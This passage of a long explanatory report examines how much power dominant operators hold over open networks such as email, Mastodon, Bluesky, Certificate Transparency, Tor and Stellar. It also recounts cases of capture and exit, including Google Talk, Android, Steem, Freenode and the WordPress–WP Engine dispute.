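In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which specifies how receiving servers should handle mail that fails a check on its sender. Adoption then jumped, according to Berezin's data. By July 2026, 458,467 domains published such a record, but only 46.9% set a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had copied exactly, requests no action. The two companies, both large receivers of mail, had changed what many domains publish without amending any standard, although most domains did only the minimum.

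A domain that outsources its mail gets post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, only if its provider supports it. *They Will See Johnny's Message* found that Google supported it and that Microsoft did not in any snapshot. This complicates Marlinspike's argument that federated protocols stop changing, because one decision at Google upgraded all its customers. Smaller operators weren't necessarily slow either. Of 52,596 domains that host their own webmail, a net 3,189 gained support in two weeks.

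If Google closed its mail service, a company with its own domain could point its MX record at another provider and keep every address. It would lose any stored mail it hadn't backed up. People with gmail.com addresses would also lose their addresses, because Google owns the domain. Email therefore protects users against an operator shutting down much better if they own their domain names.

A hostile Google would be harder to deal with, because senders can't move their recipients to another provider. Berezin points out that a rejected message has no fallback. A reader who runs a family mail server replied that Google usually marks the server's mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail lists it as blocked, for no reason the reader could find. The threat can also come from a government. Liu and colleagues note that American warrants can cover mail that Google holds for people who have never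 lived in the United States.

### Mastodon

Mastodon servers exchange posts through an open protocol, and each has its own administrators and rules. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), an early large study of who runs these servers, found that a tenth of them had almost half of the users, and that three hosting networks carried almost two thirds of the users. 92% of users belonged to one connected group. Losing five hosting networks would have cut this to 46%, and losing ten servers would have removed almost half of all posts.

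More recent figures are patchier. *Federating Governance* (2026) used August 2024 data on 6,660 servers and again found a few very large servers and many small ones. It excluded mastodon.social because it was the "default" server and the only one with over 10 million users. That figure looks too high, since Jeong and colleagues put all of Mastodon at about 15 million accounts in 2024.

*Fediverse Sharing* (2025) looked at 20,456 Mastodon users who had exchanged posts with people on Threads, Meta's social network. Of these, 63.1% were on mastodon.social and the rest were spread over more than 1,400 other servers. People who talk to Threads users may not be typical, so mastodon.social's share of all Mastodon users could be much lower. It is still by far the largest server and the default choice for newcomers, and Mastodon's own developers run it.

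Hosting is harder to trace because many servers sit behind Cloudflare or Fastly, companies that relay traffic and hide where a machine is. For *Where is all of the fediverse?* (2024), the engineer benjojo set up a fake server and sent signed requests to almost every server in the fediverse, which is Mastodon plus other software that uses the same protocol. A server that receives a signed request has to fetch the sender's public key to check the signature, so benjojo could record the addresses that fetched the key. The German company Hetzner hosted over 51% of all users, and it was still the biggest host even with mastodon.social excluded.

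Counting servers gives a very different result. Of the 2,650 that ricci looked at, 24% were behind Cloudflare and only 14% were visibly at Hetzner. Some of those behind Cloudflare were presumably also at Hetzner, but most of the difference probably comes from Hetzner hosting several of the largest servers.

If Hetzner expelled all the fediverse servers it hosts, administrators with backups could rent machines elsewhere, as benjojo points out. The damage would last longer if mastodon.social closed. Its users could open new accounts on other servers, but those who hadn't moved before the closure couldn't have their followers redirected, because the old server has to do that. The other servers would continue to exchange posts.

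If the operator of mastodon.social turned hostile, it couldn't change other servers' rules. The servers studied in *Federating Governance* had a total of 28,910 rules, about four each, and every administrator can cut off a server that misbehaves. That threat is weaker against the largest server, because an administrator who cut it off would make their own users lose many of their contacts. The developers' control of the software is less worrying than in the berth protocol, because administrators choose when to install an update and can switch to one of several existing forks.

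### Bluesky's servers and apps

In *A Blue Start*, Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2026) found 38.9 million hosted Bluesky accounts on October 18, 2025. The network's directory listed 7,731 data servers, more than twice the 3,163 that answered. Several of the servers that answered returned identical lists of accounts.

Nearly all Bluesky accounts are on the company's own servers. One informal count put 1.42% of users elsewhere, which would give Bluesky a concentration score of over 9,700 out of 10,000. The independent hosts are growing but still have very few users. Connected Places' *Run down windows* reported that the European project Eurosky had passed 1,000 users and offered an account-moving tool in 26 languages. A thousand users is about one in 39,000 Bluesky accounts.

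Other parts of the network have opened to independent operators faster. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), written by the network's designers, reported that the company ran most of the indexing services and predicted that few hobbyists would run competing ones because of the cost. *Bluesky Report* (2025) described several public relays and alternative indexing services. Combined with an independent data server and app, these let people use Bluesky without using the company's servers, and the first few people had done so.

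By January 2026, Blacksky, a community founded by Black users, ran its own relay, data server, moderation and app, according to Plurality (2026). Later that year, Eurosky added its own relay and an app that can fully replace Bluesky's (Rossini, *w social public institutions and the theater of european digital sovereignty*). Small services can be cheap to run. Hunt, Carpenter and colleagues spend about €40 a month hosting astronomy feeds that 92,000 accounts request in an average week (*The Astrosky Ecosystem*, 2026).

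Bluesky's own moderation service applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). The labels can hide a post, put a warning in front of it or take it down. Anyone may run a rival service, but users have to find it and subscribe. Most people never see these alternatives because they use Bluesky's app with its default settings.

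Bluesky publishes its labels, which allowed Singh and colleagues to audit them from outside. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In a sample of 1,000 random posts, Bluesky had labelled only 22% of those they judged harmful.

They also found that Bluesky runs moderation services for five countries to comply with national law, and that users connecting from those countries can't adjust them. Turkey's had hidden 25 accounts and six posts, Germany's had issued 68 labels and Brazil's 16, while India's and Russia's had issued none. These numbers are small, but the services give a government a way to reach most of a country's users through one default app, even though an independent app could ignore the labels.

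Hunt and colleagues expect that if the company turned hostile, users would move their data to new hosts and carry on in a copy of the app. People who already have their own backup and recovery key could do so. For an ordinary account, the company's server holds both the data and the keys, so a user who hasn't prepared in advance needs the company's cooperation to leave.

### Who controls Bluesky's identity directory

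Bluesky accounts rely on a directory called PLC for their permanent identifiers. It held 66.9 million identifiers when Singh and colleagues downloaded it. In October 2025, more than 25 million of the 65.1 million identifiers then in the directory were unused, with no account behind them.

In September 2025 microcosm, a project that builds independent tools for the network, said that if Bluesky closed public access to the directory, logins would fail, relays would stop and nobody could fetch old posts. The directory's operator can't forge a change to an identity, but it could leave out the latest change or refuse to list someone.

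It could also falsify a timestamp. An owner whose key has been stolen has 72 hours to cancel the thief's changes, so a false timestamp could make a valid cancellation look late and, at worst, let the thief keep the account.

The theoretical remedy was to switch to a copy of the directory. microcosm found perhaps three public copies, each run by one person, and none could accept changes. The specification was little help for building another, because in practice the company's own software determined how the directory should behave.

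On the day microcosm published its warning, Bluesky's *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* announced that an independent association in Switzerland would run the directory and set its policies. Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025) added that the association would own the assets, including the web address, but confirmed that the company still owned and operated the directory.

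The association was formed in March 2026, according to *When the Communities Showed Up* (Nighthaven, 2026), an account of a developers' conference that Nighthaven followed online. Notes from an April session, FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026), describe the association as taking over the directory, with only one of its five board members from Bluesky. *ATmosphereConf 2026* (astral100, 2026) agrees and names all five, although Nighthaven wrote that Bluesky was still finalising the board. astral100 is an AI agent that also followed the conference online, so the agreement is useful but not decisive. astral100 also reports that Bluesky's Daniel Holmgren presented the association as a defence against an "evil" version of the company.

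The technical side has improved as well. Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) announced software for keeping a live copy of the directory and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the Internet's standards. It said any major change to how public data moves through the network should go through that group, which would limit Bluesky's power over the specification.

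A copy still doesn't show which of two conflicting changes came first. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) has one central server determine the order. *A very experimental PLC implementation which uses BFT consensus for decentralization* would have several operators determine it together, using the kind of agreement the berth protocol relies on, but its developer says it isn't ready for use.

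An independent directory protects users from Bluesky as directory operator but does little to protect them from Bluesky as host. The company holds the recovery keys of most accounts, so it could sign a change to any of those accounts, and even an honestly run directory would publish the change because the signature would be valid.

### Certificate Transparency

One member of the new board, Filippo Valsorda, works on transparency logs, which make it hard for the keeper of a record to rewrite it unnoticed. The largest such system, Certificate Transparency, covers the Web. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google, and somebody used them to spy on users in Iran.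 Google's engineers then designed public logs where site owners could look for certificates they hadn't requested.

Each log is a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the document changes at all. Take four certificates, A, B, C and D:

1. The log computes a fingerprint for each certificate.
2. It joins the fingerprints of A and B and hashes the result, which gives AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
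3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them to get the root, one fingerprint that depends on every certificate in the log. It then signs the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To check C, an auditor needs only the fingerprint of D and the value AB. The auditor computes the rest and compares the result with the signed root. In a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte.

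A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose two more certificates, E and F, are added to the first four. The new root is the hash of the old root joined with EF, the combined hash of E and F. The log supplies EF, and the auditor, who kept the old root, computes the new one. If somebody had altered or deleted C in the meantime, the result wouldn't match the log's new root.

These proofs don't stop a log's operator from keeping two trees, each consistent with itself, and showing one to auditors and the other to a victim. To detect this, the auditors and the victim have to compare the signed roots they have received. Ordinary browsers do little of this comparison.

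Browsers therefore don't rely on one log. A log that receives a certificate returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Chrome requires two of these promises for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, and they must come from at least two operators. Apple has a similar rule. To hide a false certificate, an attacker would need a certificate authority and two log operators to cooperate.

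In 2015 Google found in Certificate Transparency logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued test certificates for google.com without permission. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

Certificate Transparency has also survived the loss of logs. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably due to a hardware fault, gave one of DigiCert's logs a root that didn't match its contents. DigiCert had already signed that root, so it couldn't repair the log. Browsers stopped accepting new entries from it, but website owners hardly noticed because there were other logs to use.

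Google built Certificate Transparency, and Chrome at first required one of the promises to log each certificate to come from a Google log. Every certificate authority therefore depended on Google. Chrome dropped this rule for certificates issued from April 2022, when enough other organisations ran reliable logs. By 2025 these included Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt, and Chrome could have done without Google's logs if the others had added capacity.

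Google's other role, deciding which logs Chrome accepts, is harder to replace. Firefox, which began to enforce Certificate Transparency in 2025, builds its own list from Chrome's, while Apple keeps a separate one. If Google removed a rival's log without good reason, certificate authorities would have to stop using that log, because websites need to work in the most popular browser. Outsiders could see that Google had removed the log, but they would have no vote on reversing the decision.

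### Tor's directory authorities

Tor hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through three relays. Anyone may run a relay, so an attacker could add thousands of them, or give a victim a false list containing only relays the attacker runs. To prevent the second attack, nine servers called directory authorities vote every hour on which relays exist and what each can be used for. Most of their operators are volunteers whom the Tor community knows well.

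Ten minutes before the hour, each authority publishes its view of the network. The authorities collect one another's views and combine them into one list by fixed rules. A relay goes on the list if more than half of the authorities include it, and its listed speed is the median of their measurements. Each authority then signs the list. Tor users' software accepts it if more than half of the authorities, meaning at least five, have signed.

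All authorities have equal votes, and the network can keep running if any four fail. If five failed, users could keep using an old list for about a day. In January 2010, when Tor had only seven authorities, intruders broke into two of them, too few to sign a false list. The intruders seem to have wanted only computing power and may not have realised what the machines were for. But one of the machines held the source code of the Tor software, and changing that could have done far more harm than controlling two votes.

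Requiring five signatures out of nine also lets a single dishonest authority split the vote, because two groups of five can have only one member in common. That authority could send one vote to four of the others and a different vote to the remaining four. Each group would compute its own list, the dishonest authority would sign both, and both would be valid. Zhongtang Luo and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2024. Requiring seven signatures would block it, but then any three failures would stop the vote.

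The addresses and keys of Tor's authorities are part of the Tor software, so whoever approves changes to the software decides who the authorities are. In November 2022 a new release dropped the authority Faravahar until its operator moved it away from Team Cymru, a company that sells data about Internet traffic. The decision was sensible and Tor made it openly, but it shows that whoever controls the software can remove an authority without a vote.

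If the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the software, disappeared, the authorities could keep voting for years with the existing list. If it turned hostile, it could release a version that lists nine authorities of its own. Somebody would probably notice, because the source code is public and other people can check that the published program matches it, but many users install updates immediately and might already have the hostile version by then.

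### Stellar after 2019

Each operator on Stellar chooses which others to rely on, so in theory nobody keeps a list of trusted operators for the whole network. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* examined the operators' choices and found that the whole network would stop if two particular nodes failed, both of them run by the Stellar Development Foundation, which built the network.

In May 2019 the network stopped for about an hour after several nodes went offline. The record stayed consistent, as the design intends. The operators then reorganised, using new software to group nodes by owner, so that an organisation with three nodes counts once and still takes part if one fails. The software requires about two thirds of the organisations to agree.

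By the early 2020s the core of the Stellar network consisted of seven organisations, including the Foundation. A two-thirds quorum therefore required five of them, the same number as in the berth protocol. In April 2021 several nodes, including some of the Foundation's, stopped checking payments. Some exchanges suspended trading in Stellar's currency as a precaution, but the network kept running, whereas two years earlier the loss of the Foundation's nodes would have halted it.

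The Foundation still writes the program that nearly all the operators run, and it publishes a recommended configuration that newcomers tend to copy. In January 2024 its engineers found a bug shortly before a major upgrade, and the Foundation said its nodes wouldn't vote for the upgrade on the planned date. The other six organisations had enough votes to go ahead, but the upgrade waited until February. Waiting was probably wise, and calling it capture would be unfair. Still, the operators followed the Foundation's advice when they were free to ignore it, and measurements of quorums can't detect that kind of influence.

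### Who keeps the list

Operators are much more equal in networks that limit them to an approved list than in networks anyone can join. Each of Tor's nine directory authorities has one vote, whereas Google receives mail for more than a fifth of popular domains and the company behind Bluesky hosts nearly every Bluesky account.

| Network | Operators that could deceive users together | Operators whose failure would stop it | Who decides which operators count |
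|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency in Chrome | 2, with a certificate authority | All but one | Google |
| Tor | 1 for two conflicting lists, 5 for any list they like | 5 of 9 | The Tor Project |
| Stellar, with seven core organisations | 3 | 3 of 7 | Each operator, though many follow the Foundation |
| Bluesky's directory | 1, within limits | 1 | Bluesky, then the Swiss association |

The list explains only part of the difference. Logs and directory authorities do a narrow, mechanical job and have no users of their own to attract, so nothing makes one of them grow at the others' expense. Email providers have customers, who prefer a service with good filters. Even if a list approved only seven email providers, one of them might well end up holding most of the mailboxes.

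The privilege that the operators lack mostly belongs to whoever maintains the software that reads the list. Google doesn't need a special log to control Certificate Transparency in Chrome, and the Tor Project doesn't need a tenth authority. How much this matters depends on whether users can get a different list. Apple's separate list limits Google a little. A certificate that has to work in both Chrome and Safari needs logs that both companies accept, so Google can exclude a log, but its approval alone isn't enough. Stellar's operators can change their own lists within minutes. Tor's users would have to install different software, which would make them stand out and defeat the purpose of an anonymity network.

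The seven shipping lines could keep the list out of the builder's releases. Each instance would store the list as part of the shared record and accept a new list only if five members of the old one had signed it. The builder could still publish a version that ignored this rule, so the lines would need to check each release before installing it, or run a second program that rejects any list without five signatures.

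## Histories of capture and of attempts to leave

In most of the networks researchers have measured, the strongest party hasn't yet fought the others openly. In five better-known cases, one party withdrew from an open network or used its control of something attached to an open system to get its way. The others had to accept this, go to court or leave.

### Google Talk and XMPP

Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 and soon connected it to other services through the open messaging standard XMPP. A student with an account on a university's chat server could exchange messages with a Gmail user. On its page for developers, Google called the service "fully interoperable" with others that supported the standard.

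Google controlled its users' gmail.com addresses, the apps most of them used and the server that connected them to everyone else, even though it didn't control XMPP itself.

In May 2013 Google announced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that didn't support XMPP. Google's Nikhyl Singhal told The Verge that the company had built Talk to help business users communicate and now wanted something social and always available (quoted in Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?*, 2013). The digital-rights group EFF called the change a step backward and pointed out that Hangouts also removed the option to turn off archiving for all chats.

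The withdrawal was slow and confusing. Some XMPP connections kept working after the announcement. In February 2015 Google retired its Talk program for Windows and promoted Hangouts instead. The XMPP Standards Foundation's *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (2015) reported that contacts still looked reachable afterwards, but that messages from other servers never arrived in Hangouts.

Other operators could complain but couldn't make Google stay. In *Introducing Google Cloud Messaging XMPP Endpoint*, posted to a mailing list for universities, Jesse (2013) expected to have to maintain as many as three chat services, one each for Google, Microsoft and XMPP. Jesse also saw a possible benefit in Google's departure, because Google had been "sucking the oxygen out of open standards development".

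When Google left the XMPP network, the remaining users kept their servers, addresses and software but lost their contacts at Google. In the exit model, users lose contacts when they leave an operator, but these users lost theirs because the operator left. Gmail users who preferred XMPP could open an account elsewhere, but they couldn't take their gmail.com addresses with them.

It is hard to establish that Google caused XMPP's decline, as people often claim, because phone apps such as WhatsApp were growing quickly at the time and would have attracted many of the same users anyway. Google also didn't capture XMPP in the strict sense, since it changed none of the protocol's rules. The open specification let the other members of the network carry on without Google, the largest member, but couldn't prevent it from leaving.

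### Android

Google publishes the source code of Android, the operating system on about 72% of the world's smartphones, and anyone may copy and change it. The code doesn't include Google's own apps, such as Maps, YouTube and the Play Store, where most users get their other apps. It also doesn't include Google Play Services, a program that many other companies' apps rely on. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) argues that Google's power over Android comes from these additions, because a competitor would have to rebuild them all.

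Google also had contracts with phone makers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Distribution agreements. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements. To get the Play Store and Google's search app, a manufacturer had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved.
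- Revenue-share agreements. Google shared advertising income with manufacturers and phone networks that kept rival search services off an agreed range of devices.

The anti-fragmentation agreements deterred manufacturers from selling devices with independent versions of Android, which its licence allowed anyone to do. A manufacturer with 50 models that tried an independent version on one would have risked losing the Play Store on the other 49. The European Commission found that the agreements had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version of Android.

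In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. Google appealed and said that "Android has created more choice for everyone, not less", as BusinessLive's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022) reported. The EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about certain revenue-share agreements and cut the fine to €4.125 billion.

On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in the Android case. It accepted that people tend to stick with pre-installed apps, and that Google hadn't shown that the quality of its apps or users' preferences alone explained what people used. It also upheld the finding that the anti-fragmentation agreements strengthened Google's dominance. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make similar abuses easier to prove.

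European users now get a choice of browser and search app, and manufacturers can install rival apps without losing the Play Store. Google now charges device makers for apps it used to bundle. The final judgment came eight years after the Commission's decision, and by then a competitor would have had to win users from a very well-established product.

Amazon uses an independent version of Android on its tablets, but its phone without Google's services sold badly. In China, where the government blocks most of Google's services, phones without them are normal and other app stores have thrived. Android's published code was enough to build a competitive phone there because no local rival had the Play Store either.

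### Steem and Hive

Steem is a blockchain that stores the posts of the social network Steemit and pays popular authors in tokens. In early 2020, anyone could download its whole record, including every account and balance, and run its software.

A group of 21 operators, called witnesses, added new entries to the record. Token holders elected 20 of them, and the remaining seat rotated. *SteemOps* (2021) explains that users had to lock tokens to vote and could withdraw them only in 13 weekly instalments. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and all of its locked tokens counted towards each vote. A holder with 20% of all tokens could therefore fill all 20 elected seats if opponents voted with only 15%. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had already found that the seats rarely changed hands and that a few large holders might control them.

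Steemit Inc., the company that founded the Steem blockchain, had a large reserve of tokens from the network's first days and had said it wouldn't vote with them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company. Press reports put the reserve at about 20% of all tokens, while *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that token holders govern, gives 30%.

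The witnesses changed the rules to freeze Sun's tokens before he could vote with them. Sun blamed "hackers", according to CoinDesk (2020). He had some reason to be angry, because he had just bought the tokens and the witnesses froze them over what he might do. They replied that the reserve had always come with a promise about how it would be used.

On March 2 the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up some of their customers' tokens and used them to vote for Sun's candidates. Sun's side took all 20 elected seats and lifted the freeze. The customers hadn't agreed to this, and the exchanges had to wait up to 13 weeks to get all the tokens back. Binance's chief executive said the exchange had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. The proofs about quorums don't help here, because they assume that an attacker can't choose the members.

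On March 20 many users moved to a new blockchain, Hive. It copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances but left out Sun's holdings, and each user's existing keys worked on both chains. Binance and Huobi now supported Hive. ForkLog reported that Hive also made holders wait 30 days before they could vote with newly locked tokens, which would give other holders time to notice a similar attack.

The people who left Steem for Hive had to give up the Steem name, the website and Steemit Inc.'s money. In May 2020 Steem's new witnesses seized tokens worth about $5 million from accounts that mostly belonged to opponents of the takeover. Those users kept their balances on Hive.

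Hive succeeded by copying a network and leaving one holder out, but a majority can do the same to a holder who has done nothing wrong.

### Freenode and Libera.Chat

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is an open protocol for group chat that dates from the 1980s. Many free-software projects used Freenode, a volunteer-run IRC network, to help their users. It had between 75,000 and 90,000 users in 2021, according to *Freenode IRC staff resign en masse* (Salter, 2021).

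Freenode's volunteers didn't own the network's name. In 2017 the head of staff, Christel Dahlskjaer, set up Freenode Limited and transferred the company to the entrepreneur Andrew Lee. Libera Chat, which departing staff later founded, says that the sale covered the domain name and other unspecified assets, and that the staff were assured that Lee's VPN company, Private Internet Access, would have no influence over operations.

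Early in 2021, the logo of Shells, a company Lee had co-founded, appeared on Freenode's website. Staff objected, Dahlskjaer resigned, and the staff elected Tom Wesley as the new head. On May 11, Lee appointed someone else to oversee the network's infrastructure, according to the encyclopedia article *Libera Chat*.

Lee's account, which LWN summarised, was different. He said that Shells had been sponsoring Freenode with $3,000 a month and that harassment over this drove Dahlskjaer out. He said he then fought with Wesley, partly over who controlled the domain registrations. Former staff denied the harassment. It's FOSS complained that much of the coverage consisted of personal attacks on Lee and that parts of the story didn't make sense. Both sides agree that they were fighting over control of the network. Staff said their lawyers saw little chance of overturning the contract.

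On May 19 most of Freenode's staff resigned and opened Libera.Chat, which they had been preparing as a precaution. A Swedish non-profit association runs it, and every staff member has an equal stake. All of Freenode's major groups of channels had counterparts on the new network within a day, according to the University of Cologne's *Freenode staff mass resignation* (2021).

Freenode's new managers then gave users more reasons to leave. *Freenode is dead. Long live IRC?* describes how they took over channels and threw out their moderators, probably for mentioning Libera.Chat. In June they deleted the network's database of registered names and channels, so even users who had stayed had to register again.

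Projects had to register their names and channels again on Libera.Chat and update every web page that directed people to Freenode. They lost little else, because IRC servers store almost no history. Lee kept the database of user accounts until Freenode deleted it, and leaving did not let former users retrieve the data it held about them.

### WordPress cuts off WP Engine

WordPress, which runs more than 40% of all websites, is free software that anyone may copy, change or sell. But by default, each site gets its updates from WordPress.org, which also distributes over 60,000 plugins (programs that add features to a site). Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, controls WordPress.org and is chief executive of Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. The non-profit WordPress Foundation owns the trademark and has licensed its commercial use to Automattic.

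WP Engine, a competing host with more than 200,000 sites, made money from WordPress, and Mullenweg accused it of giving little back, misusing the trademark and disabling important features. Automattic wanted 8% of WP Engine's revenue, in money or staff time. WP Engine called this extortion and, in a legal letter, alleged that Automattic's finance chief had threatened to "go to war" unless WP Engine paid. *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) reproduces part of the letter.

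On September 25, 2024, WordPress.org blocked WP Engine's servers. WP Engine's customers could no longer update plugins in the usual way, and WordPress.org told them to contact their host, as Robertson (2026) recounts in *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?*. Robertson works for a competitor of WP Engine and sits on the technical steering committee of FAIR, a project to replace WordPress.org's update service. WordPress.org temporarily lifted the block after two days. By September 30, WP Engine had built a substitute that let customers update as before. WP Engine's daily cancellation requests rose 14% after the block, according to TechRadar's *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access*.

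On October 12 WordPress.org took over the directory listing of Advanced Custom Fields, one of WP Engine's most popular plugins, and replaced the plugin with its own modified version under a new name. WordPress.org said it had fixed a security problem and removed advertising for paid features. Sites that still got the plugin from WordPress.org could receive the replacement through a routine update, and their owners might never realize they had a choice.

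Digital signatures would have helped with only some of this. *Release signing can make a second WordPress update server safe to use* (Robertson, 2026) reports that WordPress's only signing key expired in April 2021 and that its updater has skipped the signature check by default since June 2024. A valid signature lets a site trust an update from any server, but it can't make WordPress.org restore access to its own server. If sites had also checked each plugin against its developer's key, they would have rejected the replacement for Advanced Custom Fields.

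Robertson also gives the best argument for a central update service, which is that one operator can publish an urgent fix for every site.

### The lawsuit so far

WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg on October 2, 2024. On December 10, 76 days after the block, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered the defendants to restore WP Engine's access and return the plugin while the case continued. She found that WP Engine would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, according to Engadget's *WP Engine wins preliminary injunction in WordPress legal battle*. Mullenweg had lost 159 employees, who took a buyout he offered to anyone who disagreed with him.

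Both sides have called nearly every ruling since then a victory. In September 2025 the court dismissed WP Engine's antitrust and extortion claims but let most of the others proceed. Mullenweg's *Legal win* (2025) called the ruling a win for everyone who maintains open-source software, while WP Engine stressed that most of its claims had survived.

WP Engine then rewrote its antitrust claims using documents obtained in the case. It alleged that Mullenweg had planned to demand similar royalties from ten other hosts, according to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*. Automattic replied that this was nothing new.

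On September 24, 2026, the court allowed WP Engine's antitrust claims to proceed but dismissed its digital extortion claim. Montti (2026), in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*, counts seven wins for Automattic in the ruling. Koenig (2026), in *WordPress Parent Ducks Extortion But Not Antitrust Claims*, reports that the judge let Automattic's trademark infringement counterclaims against WP Engine stand but dismissed Automattic's accusations of false advertising.

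These rulings address only whether the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true. No court has yet decided whether cutting off WP Engine was illegal or whether WP Engine misused the WordPress name.

WP Engine has also asked the court to penalise the defendants for failing to preserve evidence. In October 2026 a judge said he was leaning against the request, according to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026). He called a post by Mullenweg about disappearing messages "admittedly problematic" but said he had not seen enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

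WP Engine's lawyers now want to dissolve the WordPress Foundation, according to webhosting.today's *WP Engine counsel seeks WordPress Foundation dissolution as WordCamp Europe opens* (2026). Mullenweg called their campaign "paperclip-maximizing legal torture".

### FAIR, the federated alternative

In January 2025 two well-known WordPress figures, Joost de Valk and Karim Marucchi, were proposing changes to how the project was run. Mullenweg deactivated their WordPress.org accounts and published *Joost/Karim Fork*, in which he praised their integrity, suggested a name for their fork and told them to "go do the work".

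The FAIR project started in June 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. It set out to replace WordPress's distribution system without changing the WordPress software. Each plugin has a cryptographic identity that it keeps wherever its files are stored, so a site can check an update from any server. A service called AspireCloud mirrors the plugins on WordPress.org and indexes others. Independent "labelers" can warn about unsafe plugins, so a plugin's distributor doesn't have to be the one that judges it.

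*FAIR*, an insider's account, reports that the software worked and that a site could get all its updates from AspireCloud instead of WordPress.org. But around the start of 2026, a bad release broke the update process for some users, who had to repair it by hand, and WordPress's official X account mocked the project. Search Engine Journal's *WordPress X Account’s ‘Childish’ Trolling Causes Backlash* covered both.

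FAIR's larger problem was money. LWN noted at the launch that the announcement named no financial backers, which was unusual for such a project. The two founders, De Valk and Marucchi, left in February 2026. In *FAIR, WordPress, and Knowing When to Stop*, they wrote that hosting companies didn't want to pay, take the risk or be drawn into the dispute, and found the existing situation "predictable enough".

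Suppose a neutral update network costs $2 million a year and protects ten hosts that each value the protection at $400,000. Together, the hosts get $4 million worth of protection for $2 million. But a host that pays the whole bill loses $1.6 million, and a host that pays nothing is still protected if the others fund the network. De Valk and Marucchi admitted that their experience with the hosts gave them some sympathy for Mullenweg's complaint about companies that profit from WordPress without contributing.

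FAIR continues without them. It has no board or major funding from the WordPress industry, but it has published several more releases and is adapting its system to TYPO3, a smaller website program that is popular in Germany. It hopes that European rules on software security, due in December 2027, will create demand.

FAIR also has a central dependency. *What's going on with FAIR package manager* (2026) points out that FAIR's identities rely on the same PLC directory as Bluesky's. If that directory failed, sites couldn't look up the keys they need to check plugins. The project avoided depending on one company's update server but came to depend on another company's directory, though the new Swiss association may make that less of a worry.

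### What people could take with them

Each case tests one of the requirements for a protocol that its builder can't capture. Control didn't depend on keeping a protocol or its specification secret in any of them.

| Case | Asset that gave control | Speed of leaving | Could identity move? | Could data move? | Could the name move? | Requirement tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Talk | Users' accounts and apps | Google withdrew over several years | Not a gmail.com address | Other servers kept theirs | XMPP kept its own | Portable identity |
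| Android | App store, background services and contracts | Few manufacturers left | Not Google accounts | Code yes, Google's apps no | No | Rules that cover assets outside the code |
| Steem | Tokens that elect the operators | Fork 18 days after the exchanges' vote | Yes, with the same keys | Yes, in full | No | No single admitter of members |
| Freenode | Company and domain name | Major projects within a day, others over weeks | Only by registering again | Little to move | No | Rules that cover assets outside the code |
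| WordPress | Update server and plugin directory | One host built a substitute in 5 days | Sites yes, plugin listings no | Yes | No | No sole directory |

People left fastest where they could use the old and new services at once and knew where everyone else was going. IRC users could connect to Freenode and Libera.Chat in the same program, so trying the new network took little effort. Freenode's staff had also left together, so projects didn't have to choose among several successors. In terms of the exit model, switching was easy and users kept most of their contacts.

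Portable identity helped users leave but wasn't essential. Libera.Chat succeeded even though everybody had to register again, because typing a nickname and password takes a minute. Portable identity would matter far more for a shipping line whose identity was attached to years of signed deals.

The WordPress exit was different because WP Engine's customers wanted to stay on WordPress. They needed updates, and WP Engine, as their host, could arrange a new source without asking them to do anything. It had the engineers to do this in five days, which a small host might not have managed. It still went to court because it also wanted its place in the official directory back.

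In four of the five cases, the party in control kept the name. This harms newcomers more than existing members. Freenode's regular users heard about Libera.Chat within hours, but someone following an old manual would still have gone to Freenode.

### Is the right to fork enough?

In *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (2026), Robertson compares seven forks and shows that a fork keeps the code, while the name, the domain, the update channel and the right to change the licence may stay with somebody else. The common view that the right to fork protects users overlooks this. Marlinspike shared that view, and Mullenweg's invitation to De Valk and Marucchi reflects it.

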